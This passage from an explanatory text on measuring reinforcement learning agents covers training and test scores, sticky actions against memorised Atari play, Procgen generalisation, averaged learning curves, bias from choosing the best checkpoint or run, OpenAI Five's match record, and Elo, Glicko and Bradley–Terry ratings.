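Researchers agree less on how long to train agents. The old standard was 200 million frames, but experiments now also use 400,000, 4 million, 40 million or 100 million. Castro suspects this is mostly because of computing costs. The ranking of algorithms can depend on the length of training and on the choice of games. DQN and Rainbow, a later agent that combines several improvements to DQN, compare very differently on different subsets of games. Fewer researchers now tune their methods on some games and report results on others, as was done in the first benchmark.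 Castro would like less emphasis on combined scores and more analysis of individual games.

Vandergrift and colleagues give a different description of practice across reinforcement learning as a whole. They say that most papers pause training every so often to test a frozen copy of the agent, and they list DQN and several of the best-known later algorithms as examples. Castro is writing about Atari, so both descriptions may be right, but neither comes with a count of papers. A learning curve may show tests of a frozen agent even if its horizontal axis shows training time. Patterson and colleagues warn that curves from training games and curves from these tests can look much alike, and that readers may need the plot's description to tell them apart.

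Papers from 2026 use all of these methods, often in the same paper. *ChronoSRL* (2026) trains simulated agents to reach goals and tests each one on 100 episodes after every million steps. It reports the average of all 100 tests and the average of the last five. Each test measures a frozen policy, and averaging five of them reduces the effect of any one unusually good or bad test.

*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also averages scores from evaluations at regular intervals, because a final score doesn't show whether an agent learned quickly or reached that score only near the end of training. The paper relates this average to the agent's cumulative regret, though the two are only loosely related if the evaluations leave out exploratory moves.

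### What exploration does to a training score

Training scores tend to understate an agent's skill because the agent makes exploratory moves during training, which researchers usually remove or make rarer for a test. Stable-Baselines3 includes a warning about this. Vandergrift and colleagues compared training and test scores in 50 runs of DQN and 30 runs of SAC, another standard algorithm, and the frozen agents scored higher with both. The gap was fairly small, but they expect it to be much larger where a single exploratory move can throw an agent off course.

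On Atari, though, Machado and colleagues note that policies with some random moves tend to do better than policies with none, and that researchers often keep some random moves in their tests. One likely reason is that a random move can free an agent stuck repeating itself.

Dopamine is Google's software framework for reinforcement learning research. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) plotted its agents' training scores beside their scores from tests with learning stopped, averaged over five runs. They found little difference between the two and concluded that training curves are sufficient.

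That conclusion depends on Dopamine's default settings. After an early phase with more random moves, its agents move at random 1% of the time in training and 0.1% of the time in tests. Atari agents usually choose about 15 moves per second, so they make about nine random moves a minute in training and one a minute in tests. The original DQN moved at random 10% of the time in training, or about 90 times a minute.

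The gap should also widen in games where a single mistake can be fatal. In Q*bert, the player can lose a life by making one wrong move off the edge of a pyramid. Suppose an agent knows a passage of 50 moves perfectly, but any random move there is fatal. It would get through 95% of the time with Dopamine's test setting, 61% of the time with Dopamine's training setting, and about once in 200 attempts with the original DQN's training setting. In that last case, a training average would greatly understate the skill of a nearly perfect agent.

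Sometimes the lower score is the right one. Vandergrift and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to control chemical doses while running a water treatment plant. The operators pay for the exploratory doses too, and they never run the agent without exploration, so testing it without exploration would leave out part of the cost.

### Memorised games

Training scores can also overstate skill if the agent has learned to repeat particular games and would do badly in slightly different ones. Agents could easily learn to do this in the original Atari environment because its games were fully repeatable.

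An algorithm called the Brute exploits this. It records every sequence of moves it has tried and what happened after each. It follows the best sequence found so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one. One attempt is enough to learn exactly what a sequence is worth, because the game will respond the same way next time. In an earlier comparison on 55 Atari games, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45.

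To stop this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. In each frame, the environment carries out the agent's new action with a probability of 75%, and otherwise repeats the previous action:

- action carried out = the agent's new choice, with probability 0.75
- action carried out = the previous action, with probability 0.25

The delay is usually no more than two frames, about a thirtieth of a second, so an agent that watches the screen has time to adjust. The delay is a much bigger problem for an agent that replays a memorised sequence. If the sequence changes action 20 times, all 20 changes take effect on time in only about one game in 300. After the first delay, the game may no longer match the Brute's record.

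Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions. These are their average scores over the last 100 training games:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
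| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, its score fell by more than 95% in Asterix and nearly 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores hardly changed. The original scores were averages over the last 100 games, the method Machado and colleagues recommend, and they did not show that the Brute relied on replaying a sequence of actions. Testing a frozen Brute would not have shown this either, because the frozen copy would replay the same sequence.

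Random starting positions are a weaker remedy. DQN's developers had the agent do nothing for up to 30 steps at the start of each game, to vary the starting state. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule. There are so few possible starts that such a method could memorise a good sequence of actions for each one. In the game Freeway, the pause had no effect.

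Agents that do watch the screen can still depend on the levels they trained on. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 games that can generate a nearly endless supply of levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on levels they had never seen. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

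In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as in an ordinary Atari game. Each episode started at the first level and ended when the agent failed. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, which Cobbe and colleagues call "an illusion of meaningful progress". Tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

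The number of training levels an agent needs depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 training levels were enough to bring scores on new levels up to training scores in MiniGrid, a set of simple tasks on a grid, while more than 10,000 were needed in Procgen. In some Procgen games, however, the gap between training and new levels was small because the agents played badly on both, so a small gap doesn't always mean that an agent plays well.

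Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. A player who understood the original game should have had no trouble with these versions. The agents' scores dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs, while people did not have this problem. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts that work only in the original game.

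The training scores are still accurate. Someone who only wants a high score in standard Asterix can use the Brute and get 6,909 points. Chess also starts from the same position every time, but opponents normally make the games vary. The score is misleading when someone takes it as evidence that the agent can handle situations it hasn't met.

A training score may also reflect outside help. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026), an existing controller chooses most of the actions at first and gradually hands over to the learning agent. The paper plots how often the combined system reached its goal in the most recent 75 training episodes. Early in training, much of that success is due to the controller. The paper also plots the share of decisions made by the learning agent, so readers can take this into account.

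### Averaged curves and individual runs

Researchers usually repeat training several times and publish the average learning curve. If the curve rises smoothly, it is natural to assume that each agent improved smoothly, but that doesn't follow. Suppose an agent wins 10% of its games until it discovers a trick, and 80% from then on. In every game, it has a 1-in-200 chance of making the discovery. Each run then contains a single jump. After t games, a share of about exp(−t/200) of the runs are still waiting for it, so the average win rate over many runs is

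0.80 − 0.70 × exp(−t/200)

This is the same smooth curve as in the worked example. At game 200 the average win rate is 54%, but no agent wins at close to that rate. About 37% of the runs are still at 10%, and the other 63% are already at 80%. More training would greatly improve the agents that haven't found the trick, but not the rest. The average learning cost is again 140 wins, but one run in 20 takes more than 600 games to find the trick and misses over 420 wins.

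Psychologists have known about this problem since the 1930s. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, argues that averaging over groups of animals helped make learning seem slow and gradual, when many individuals go from novice to expert quickly. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* makes the same point about people discovering a rule for sorting things into categories. Because they find the rule at different times, the average at each stage mixes people who know it with people who don't. The paper cites the psychologist William Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average.

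*Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* plots separate curves for 20 rodents learning a task. Most changes in their success rates happened within 10 to 20 trials, and some almost from one trial to the next. Half the animals first improved in the first session and the other half in the second. Several later got worse for a while, but an average over all 20 would largely hide these declines.

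But individuals sometimes learn gradually. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted a curve to each rat's responses separately, as Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam had suggested in 2004. The rats often started responding late, but their response rates then rose fairly gradually. Averaging these rats' curves would hide the late starts more than any sudden jumps.

Game-playing agents can differ just as much from one run to another. After 10 million frames of Freeway, Machado and colleagues' five DQN runs averaged 13.8 points with a standard deviation of 8.1. After 50 million frames, they averaged 31.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The early average probably combines runs that had nearly mastered the game with runs that had barely begun to learn it.

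Differences between runs can also last until the end of training. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The average final score was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250. In PuddleWorld, another simple task, about 5% of runs went very badly. An experiment with ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and one with five runs, as in the Dopamine comparison, would have a 77% chance.

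Patterson and colleagues suggest also showing the learning curve of the median agent, the one whose overall performance ranks in the middle. In their Mountain Car experiment, this agent's curve was far more uneven than the average curve over all runs.

Even a plot of a single run can hide a sudden jump in win rate if each point is an average over many games. If an agent's win rate jumps from 10% to 80% at game 500, its average over the last 100 games won't reach 80% until about game 600, and the plot will look like 100 games of steady improvement.

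## Choosing which version and which games to report

Even after an agent stops learning, luck makes some of its versions and games look better than others. Researchers who report only the best results will overstate how well it plays. Early losses lower a cumulative score less as the record gets longer, but a longer record can make this overstatement worse because it gives researchers more results to choose from.

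### The best of many checkpoints

Suppose researchers save 50 checkpoints during training and test each one in 100 games against the same opponent. Unknown to them, the agent learned nothing in this period, and every checkpoint has a true win rate of 50%. Each measured win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

A single checkpoint has only a 1.76% chance of winning 61 or more of its games. But the chance that all 50 fall short of 61 is (1 − 0.0176)^50, or about 41%, so at least one of them gets there 59% of the time. Doing the same for every possible score gives the average result of the best checkpoint:

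expected best number of wins = sum over k from 1 to 100 of (1 − F(k)^50)

Here F(k) is the chance that one checkpoint wins fewer than k games. The sum is 61.2, so the researchers can expect to report a win rate of about 61% for an agent that wins half its games.

A good approximation for other cases is

expected best score ≈ true win rate + z × standard error

where z depends only on the number of checkpoints. It is about 1.5 for 10 checkpoints, 2.2 for 50 and 3.2 for 1,000.

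| Checkpoints, all truly at 50% | Test games for each | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 58% |
| 50 | 20 | 75% |
| 50 | 100 | 61% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 66% |

The number of games per test matters more than the number of checkpoints. With 50 tests of 20 games each, the most games per test that Stable-Baselines3 recommends, the highest score is nearly useless as an estimate of skill.

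The remedy, which Machado and colleagues also recommend, is to test the chosen checkpoint again in new games and report only those results. Its luck in the first test doesn't carry over, so it will win 50% of the new games on average. A second test of 1,000 games adds only a fifth to the 5,000 games already played, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The researchers then have to accept the result, because if they retested their top five checkpoints in 100 games each and reported the best of the new scores, the reported win rate would be too high again, at about 56%.

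Usually the checkpoints do differ, so it is worth choosing the best one. Suppose the true win rates of the 50 checkpoints vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the standard error of each test. On average, the checkpoint with the best test score will show about 66%, but its true win rate will be about 58%. It is better than the average checkpoint, but reporting its test score overstates its skill by about 8 points. The researchers have also probably missed the strongest checkpoint, which has a true win rate of about 61%.

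*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the risk of missing the best policy in a training run. It compares common ways of choosing a policy, using one standard algorithm on simulated control tasks. Researchers usually take either the last policy or the best of those they tested at intervals. Both choices could fall well short of the best policy the agent had reached during training. They also waste computing time, since the agent may have reached the reported level long before training ended.

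Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend choosing the policy in a separate validation step, with a limit on how much computing it uses. In other kinds of machine learning, researchers routinely set data aside for such choices. More careful validation leads to a better choice of policy, but researchers still need to test that policy again in new games before reporting its score.

### The best of several training runs

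Researchers can also choose among whole training runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that reporting only the best run changes what the score describes. If A is the original algorithm, then training it N times and keeping the best result is a different algorithm, which they call A^N. Someone who wants a strong agent can train ten and keep the best, but those ten runs together make up a single run of A^N, with N equal to ten. To find out how well A^N usually does, researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure several times.

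A^N also misses more wins while learning. In the worked example, one agent misses about 140, so ten miss about 1,400, even if nine of them never appear in the report. A contest can openly score each entrant by its best try, as Epoch AI does by counting the better of two playthroughs in its board-game test, but then every entrant has to get the same number of tries.

Agarwal and colleagues found cases where competing algorithms were not scored in the same way. They studied Atari 100k, the version of the Atari test that allows just under two hours of play. The published score for an algorithm called CURL was the highest of ten evaluations during training. Its developers compared it with DER, an earlier algorithm scored without this advantage, and CURL looked better. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published results. Their own experiments,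 with 100 runs per game, strongly supported DER as the better algorithm.

For another algorithm, SUNRISE, the developers tried eight configurations, with three runs each, and chose the best one separately for every game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER by adding a dummy setting that had no effect. Although the eight "configurations" were therefore identical, picking the best of them still raised DER's score enough to explain much of SUNRISE's lead. The checkpoint calculation predicts this, since the best of eight three-run averages lies about 0.8 standard deviations above the true mean, where the standard deviation is the spread between single runs.

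Even without selection, a handful of runs often aren't enough to tell which algorithm is better. Most published Atari 100k results came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues compared the algorithm SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised artificially. Using the median score across games, they needed 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to reliably detect a 10% one. With no improvement, the two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

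"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single number. A program draws runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the range to report. The paper also recommends the interquartile mean over the median. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest, and it gives a stable estimate with far fewer runs.

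Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ranges don't measure what many users need to know. The range shows how precisely researchers know an algorithm's average, and it shrinks as they add runs. Someone who plans to train one agent needs to know how much single runs differ, and adding runs doesn't shrink that spread. Tanaka and Mahmood trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks, running each algorithm 100 times on each task. They scored each run by its average over all training episodes, so early failures counted.

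A standard algorithm failed in about 30% of its runs on a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. The usual band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't reach the scores of the failed runs. Out of 100 runs, an interquartile mean would drop 25 of the 30 failures, leaving five among the 50 runs it averages. Reporting the best of five runs would hide the failures almost completely, since all five would fail only once in about 400 attempts.

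Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. They also highlight the learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These curves show a realistic bad run, a typical one and a good one, but the method requires many more runs than most researchers can carry out. The proposal mostly complements Agarwal and colleagues' method, because comparing two algorithms and deciding whether to rely on one are different tasks.

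### Where the record begins and ends

The same problem arises with a single version of a single agent. Suppose an agent that truly wins 50% of its games plays 200 of them, and its developers divide the record into ten separate blocks of 20. The chance of 14 or more wins in a given block is 5.8%. The chance of at least one such block is

1 − (1 − 0.058)^10 ≈ 45%

So nearly half the time, the developers could truthfully report that their agent won at least 70% of 20 games in a row. If they can start the 20-game run anywhere in the record, instead of only at games 1, 21, 41 and so on, the chance rises above 80%.

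Researchers can have good reasons to leave out the start of a record, such as the first 1,000 games in the worked example, when the agent was still improving. But if they start counting just after the last bad streak, they remove bad luck along with early learning. They can avoid this by fixing the starting point before training, or by using one stretch of games to decide that the agent has levelled off and scoring it only on later games.

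Developers may also be tempted to choose when the record ends. In a match of exactly 100 games, an agent that truly wins 50% of the time has an 18% chance of finishing with at least ten more wins than losses. If its developers watch the score and stop as soon as it is ten wins ahead, playing up to 100 games otherwise, that chance rises to 32%, even if they report every game.

Games affected by technical faults are harder to handle, because some of them shouldn't count. Suppose an agent wins 50 of 100 games and a software fault affects ten of the wins and ten of the losses. Dropping all 20 games leaves the win rate at 50%. But developers are more likely to investigate a loss than a win, and if they find and drop only the ten faulty losses, the win rate rises to 56%. Developers need to apply the same check to every game, preferably without seeing who won. If the fault is in the agent's software,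 anyone who uses the agent will run into it too, so those games arguably belong in the score.

The agent's developers may also have more than one set of games to report. In October 2015, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by 5–0. *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, by the referee, Manning, describes two separate matches of five games each. In the morning games, which produced the 5–0 score, each player had an hour and then three periods of 30 seconds. In the afternoon games, the players had only the 30-second periods. The 5–0 score alone is consistent with any AlphaGo win rate from 50% to 100% over all ten games.

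It can make sense to keep the fast and slow games separate, since they test different things, and Fan thought he would do better with even more time. But the afternoon games were also part of the contest in a way, because two of the morning games began with openings the players had already tried in the afternoons, and in one of them Fan changed a move to see how AlphaGo would respond. The clean solution is to state which match will count before the first game and publish the results of both.

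### OpenAI Five's record

The much longer record of OpenAI Five shows how many of these choices can come up with one system. OpenAI Five is OpenAI's program for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A copy of the same neural network controls each of the program's heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The program learned through self-play in a limited version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes.

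These are its results against strong human teams during that run:

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of top players and commentators | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Team of Chinese stars | 0 | 1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
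| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI (2018) reports that its program won the first match, a best-of-three, but lost the third game to the human team after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the program. Berner and colleagues list that game as a loss, rather than calling it an exhibition and reporting 2–0, and note how the heroes were chosen so that readers can decide whether to count it. They also list the two private losses to Team Secret.

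The two defeats later that month came on stage at The International, the game's annual championship. Until shortly before the event, each hero had its own indestructible courier to bring it supplies, which let the program attack almost without pause. OpenAI then changed the rules so that each team shared one courier, which the enemy could kill. The program had trained under the new rule for less than a week, but OpenAI wrote afterwards that it didn't blame the change for the losses and that the program needed more training and some bug fixes.

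Counting the whole run gives 15 wins and 5 losses, or 75%. Adding four wins at an internal event in June, before this run began, gives 79%. Counting from October gives 12–0. Someone who chose October after seeing the results would be picking a convenient starting point, just like the developers with ten blocks of 20 games. But luck is a poor explanation for this pattern, because if the 20 results had come in random order, all five losses would have fallen in the first eight games only about 0.4% of the time. The opponents and rules also changed between matches, so the record isn't enough to measure exactly how much the program improved.

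The win over OG, which gets most of the attention, consists of only two games. A program as good as OG would win both a quarter of the time. The 12–0 run is stronger evidence, although a program with a true win rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of winning all 12.

Five days after beating OG, OpenAI let the public play against the program in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) announced the opening and closing times beforehand and said that all results would go automatically to a public leaderboard, so it could not stop early while the program was ahead. The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215, or 99.4%.

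Of those wins, 3,140 were games that the human team abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Berner and colleagues count them as wins because people often quit when they are losing, but they acknowledge that a few probably ended for technical or personal reasons. Leaving out all the abandoned games gives 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. This understates the win rate because it removes many games that the program was winning. The true win rate should lie between 99.0% and 99.4%, so the counting rule hardly affects it, though it does change the loss rate from 0.6% to 1.0%.

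Berner and colleagues also write in one place that the program beat 99.4% of human players, but that figure is the share of games it won. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 beat it at least once and 99.1% never did. Those 29 teams won 42 games in total, so some must have won more than once. OpenAI had opened Arena partly to find out whether people could beat the program reliably, and for that purpose the repeat winners matter more than the overall percentage.

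### One agent or several?

Between the August defeats and the win over OG, OpenAI changed both the program and the game it played. OpenAI called its method of carrying training across these changes "surgery" and used it more than twenty times. When the engineers added an input to the network, such as the time until certain creatures appeared, they gave it a weight of zero, so the changed network chose exactly the same actions as before until further training could adjust the weight. They tried to introduce rule changes gradually, by raising the share of training games under the new rules from 0% to 100%.

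The largest change came on 26 August 2018, three days after the second defeat on stage. OpenAI doubled the size of the part of the network that serves as its memory, which raised the total from 44 million weights to 157 million. With this change, the engineers couldn't copy the old behaviour exactly. They gave the new connections small random weights, as large as possible without a noticeable loss of skill.

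The August losses could be early losses of the agent that beat OG, or they could belong to a different agent. The argument for a single agent is that OpenAI designed every change to preserve what the network had learned, and says the program has trained continuously since June 2018. OpenAI says the program had about 10,000 years of play by The International and 45,000 by April. Anyone who credits the April version with all 45,000 years is treating the August version as an earlier stage of the same agent. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman seems to have agreed. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reports that he said the system typically loses at first, then adapts and wins.

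However, that remark fits the August defeats only loosely. The program learned by playing against itself and its own earlier versions, not from its games with paiN Gaming. Those games tested one checkpoint, unlike the early defeats of the tic-tac-toe program.

One argument for treating the April and August versions as two agents is that they had little in common. The April version had more than three times as many weights, played under different rules, and could use items and actions that the August version couldn't. People had made many of these changes by hand. The April version was also much stronger. OpenAI reports that it won 99.9% of its games against the August version, though this exaggerates the gap because the games used the April version's rules, which the August version had never trained on. Even so, the two played so differently that an average of their results would not show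 how good either one was.

Which side is right doesn't affect a claim about how well the April version played, because the policy that lost in August was not the one that beat OG. The August losses belong in an account of how the program reached that level, as an early point on its learning curve. The 75% record over the whole run isn't useful for either purpose. Any rule for excluding games has to apply to wins as well as losses, so someone who leaves out the five losses of August 2018 also has to leave out that month's three wins.

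DeepMind avoided some of this confusion by naming AlphaGo's versions separately. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol the following year. Okun, reporting from a Go event in China, writes that the version that later beat Ke Jie trained entirely on games that earlier versions had played against themselves. Even so, the separate names keep the earlier versions' match results apart from its own.

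OpenAI's next experiment makes the idea of a single continuous agent look even less useful as a basis for counting wins and losses. Starting on 18 May 2019, OpenAI trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch for about two months, using the final rules and network design. Rerun needed about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI Five had used, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. Its training began after the last match in the table, so it has no wins or losses against professional teams.

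Rerun's shorter training time leaves out most of the work that made it possible. OpenAI knew which design and settings to use because it had spent ten months working them out with OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues make a similar point about computing power. After training for five months on an older version of the game, they could have started again or used surgery to keep the old network. The project would have used the same amount of computing power either way, but researchers usually count only what they used after the last restart. With surgery, they write, "the line becomes much fuzzier" between what to count and what to leave out.

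The choice between surgery and restarting also affects which losses seem to belong to the final network. Because OpenAI used surgery, the August 2018 defeats look like early losses by the network that later beat OG. If it had restarted training that September, they would clearly have belonged to a discarded network. An estimate of what it took to beat OG should count the work of the whole project, including abandoned networks and failed changes, even if the final network does not descend from them.

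## Opponents that change during training, and rating systems

An agent's win rate depends partly on its opponents, which often improve at the same pace as the agent during training. The agent can then go from beginner to champion while winning about half its games. Rating systems such as Elo account for opponents' strength, but they differ in how long old results keep counting. Early losses may therefore lower a learning agent's rating for a few dozen games or for as long as the record lasts.

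### Win rates that stay near 50%

The Stratego program Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Since it played both sides of every game, its wins and losses would have been equal whether or not it improved.

Some systems also play against older copies of themselves, so their win rate reflects how fast they are improving. Suppose an agent always plays the version from 1,000 games ago and wins 57% of the time. The rate stays at 57% as long as the agent keeps improving at the same pace. If the agent levels off, the rate falls to 50% over the next 1,000 games, which a reader could easily mistake for a decline in skill. In *Reinforcement Learning Progress*, Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reports that new versions of OpenAI Five beat two-week-old versions 90 to 95% of the time. This is evidence of fast progress,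 but it doesn't show how well either version would play against people.

Programmers can also hold the win rate near 50% on purpose, because an agent learns little from games it is almost certain to win or lose. Warcraft III is a real-time strategy game with a built-in computer opponent. At the "insane" setting, this opponent sees the whole map and collects twice the normal income. In October 2026 a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented an agent that beats it in 90% of games. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that the training system continuously adjusted the built-in opponent's income to keep the agent's win rate near 50%.

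The agent loses about as often at the end of training as at the beginning, but its progress is visible in the opponent's income. In a hypothetical run, the agent might break even against an opponent with 40% of the normal income at first and 250% later. Plotting the break-even income would give a learning curve even though the win rate stayed flat. The real agent wins 90% of games against an opponent with double income, so it must have reached a break-even point above double income if the opponent's other advantages stayed the same.

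The 90% figure comes from a fixed setting, so it does measure skill, although Voss doesn't say how many games it is based on. Voss also calls the method self-play but doesn't explain how the agent combined games against itself with games against the built-in opponent.

### How an Elo rating changes after a game

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess in the early 1960s, starts with a prediction for each game. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

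expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1700. After the game, the system moves the rating towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets the size of the correction, as α does for the tic-tac-toe program's table. With K = 32, the player rated 1500 gains 24 points for beating the stronger player and drops 8 for losing.

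The order of the results affects the final rating. Suppose an agent starts at 1500 and plays two games against an opponent whose rating stays at 1500. If it loses and then wins, it drops to 1484, gains 16.7 points because its expected score is now slightly below 0.5, and ends at 1500.7. If it wins and then loses, it ends at 1499.3, so the later game counts for slightly more.

### How quickly Elo forgets

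Suppose two agents are equally skilled, but one is rated 16 points too low because it lost its first game by bad luck. Both now play opponents of about their own strength. The lower-rated agent has a lower expected score, so on average it gains slightly more rating from each game. Over many games, this small difference closes the gap, until the early loss hardly matters.

The slope of the expected-score formula determines how fast this happens. When the expected score is E, one extra rating point raises it by

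(ln 10 / 400) × E × (1 − E)

In an even match E is 0.5, so the slope is ln 10 / 1600, or 0.00144. With K = 32, each game therefore removes 32 × 0.00144 = 4.6% of the gap. After n games the remaining share is

(1 − 0.046)^n ≈ exp(−n/22)

After 22 games, a little over a third of the gap is left. After 100 games, less than 1% is left, and the early loss that first lowered the rating by 16 points now lowers it by only about 0.14. The gap closes more slowly when the matches are one-sided, because E × (1 − E) is smaller. An agent that wins 90% of its games needs about 60 games, instead of 22, to reduce the gap to a little over a third.

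The same calculation shows how far the rating of an improving agent lags behind its skill. Suppose its true strength rises by 5 points per game. Each game adds 5 points to the gap between skill and rating, and the update removes 4.6% of it. The gap stops growing when the two amounts are equal:

0.046 × gap = 5, so gap ≈ 109 points

This calculation treats the expected-score curve as a straight line. Without that approximation, an agent playing evenly rated opponents gains an average of 5 rating points per game if it wins 65.6% of the time, since 32 × (0.656 − 0.5) = 5. A player who wins that often is 112 points stronger than the opponent. Both methods put the rating about 110 points too low while the agent keeps improving at that pace.

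A larger K shortens the lag but makes the rating noisier. A win or loss against an equally rated opponent moves the rating by K/2 points, even if the agent's skill never changes. The table shows the trade-off for three values of K. "Memory" is the number of games after which a little over a third of an old error remains. The last column is the standard deviation of the rating for an agent of constant skill.

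| K | Memory | Lag at 5 points per game | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 games | 255 points | 37 points |
| 32 | 22 games | 112 points | 53 points |
| 64 | 11 games | 55 points | 76 points |

Choosing K is therefore much like choosing how many recent games to average. Elo gradually reduces the weight of older games instead of dropping them at a sharp cut-off, but with both methods, reducing noise makes the score slower to reflect changes in the agent's skill.

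*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also states that a rating's uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N comparisons. That holds for a rating fitted to all games at once, but not for the update formula with a fixed K. With K = 32, the random error is about 53 points after either 100 or 100,000 games, because each update reduces the weight of earlier results. A rating fitted to all games would reach the same precision after about 42 evenly matched games.

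### Ratings with uncertainty, and ratings with fixed skill

Elo applies the same K to a player with five games as to one with 5,000, unless the organisers add a special rule. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this Elo's fundamental weakness. Glickman's Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, gives each player a second number, the ratings deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Players with a large deviation typically have large rating changes, as Glickman explains in *Glicko-Boost*. A new agent's rating can therefore change quickly at first and more slowly later.

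Glicko-2 also allows for sudden surges in skill. If a player's results don't fit the rating, the system changes the rating more than usual and raises its measure of uncertainty. This helps with agents that improve in jumps, such as the agent in the discussion of averaged curves, which went from winning 10% of its games to 80% after finding a trick. Against a fixed opponent, that is a gain of 623 rating points. Elo with K = 32 would add at most about 22 points per game on average, so it would need well over 28 games to catch up.

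*TrueSkill(TM)*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes a Microsoft rating system that likewise tracks the uncertainty of each rating. The system is designed for games with any number of competitors and can infer each player's skill from team results.

A Bradley–Terry model starts from a different assumption, namely that each player has one fixed strength. If players i and j have strengths s_i and s_j, then

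chance that i beats j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

With s = 10^(rating/400), this is the same curve as Elo's, but the ratings are calculated differently. A computer finds the strengths that make the complete list of results most likely. The order of the games has no effect, so a loss in the first game lowers the rating as much as a loss to the same opponent in the latest game.

For an agent that learns, a Bradley–Terry rating therefore has the same problem as a cumulative win rate. Take the agent whose win rate climbs from 10% to 80% against one unchanging opponent. It has about 661 wins and 339 losses after 1,000 games, and the fitted rating is

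400 × log10(661/339) ≈ 116 points above the opponent

An 80% win rate corresponds to 241 points, so the fitted rating is about 125 points below the agent's final level. After 10,000 games the fitted rating is 226, still 15 points too low. An Elo rating with K = 32 would average about 240 at game 1,000, though any single reading could easily be 50 points off.

Researchers can avoid the choice by treating each saved checkpoint as a separate player. Each checkpoint's skill is fixed, so the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, and the ratings of successive checkpoints form a learning curve. Similarly, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates each language-model agent separately at each budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which gives strength as a function of budget.

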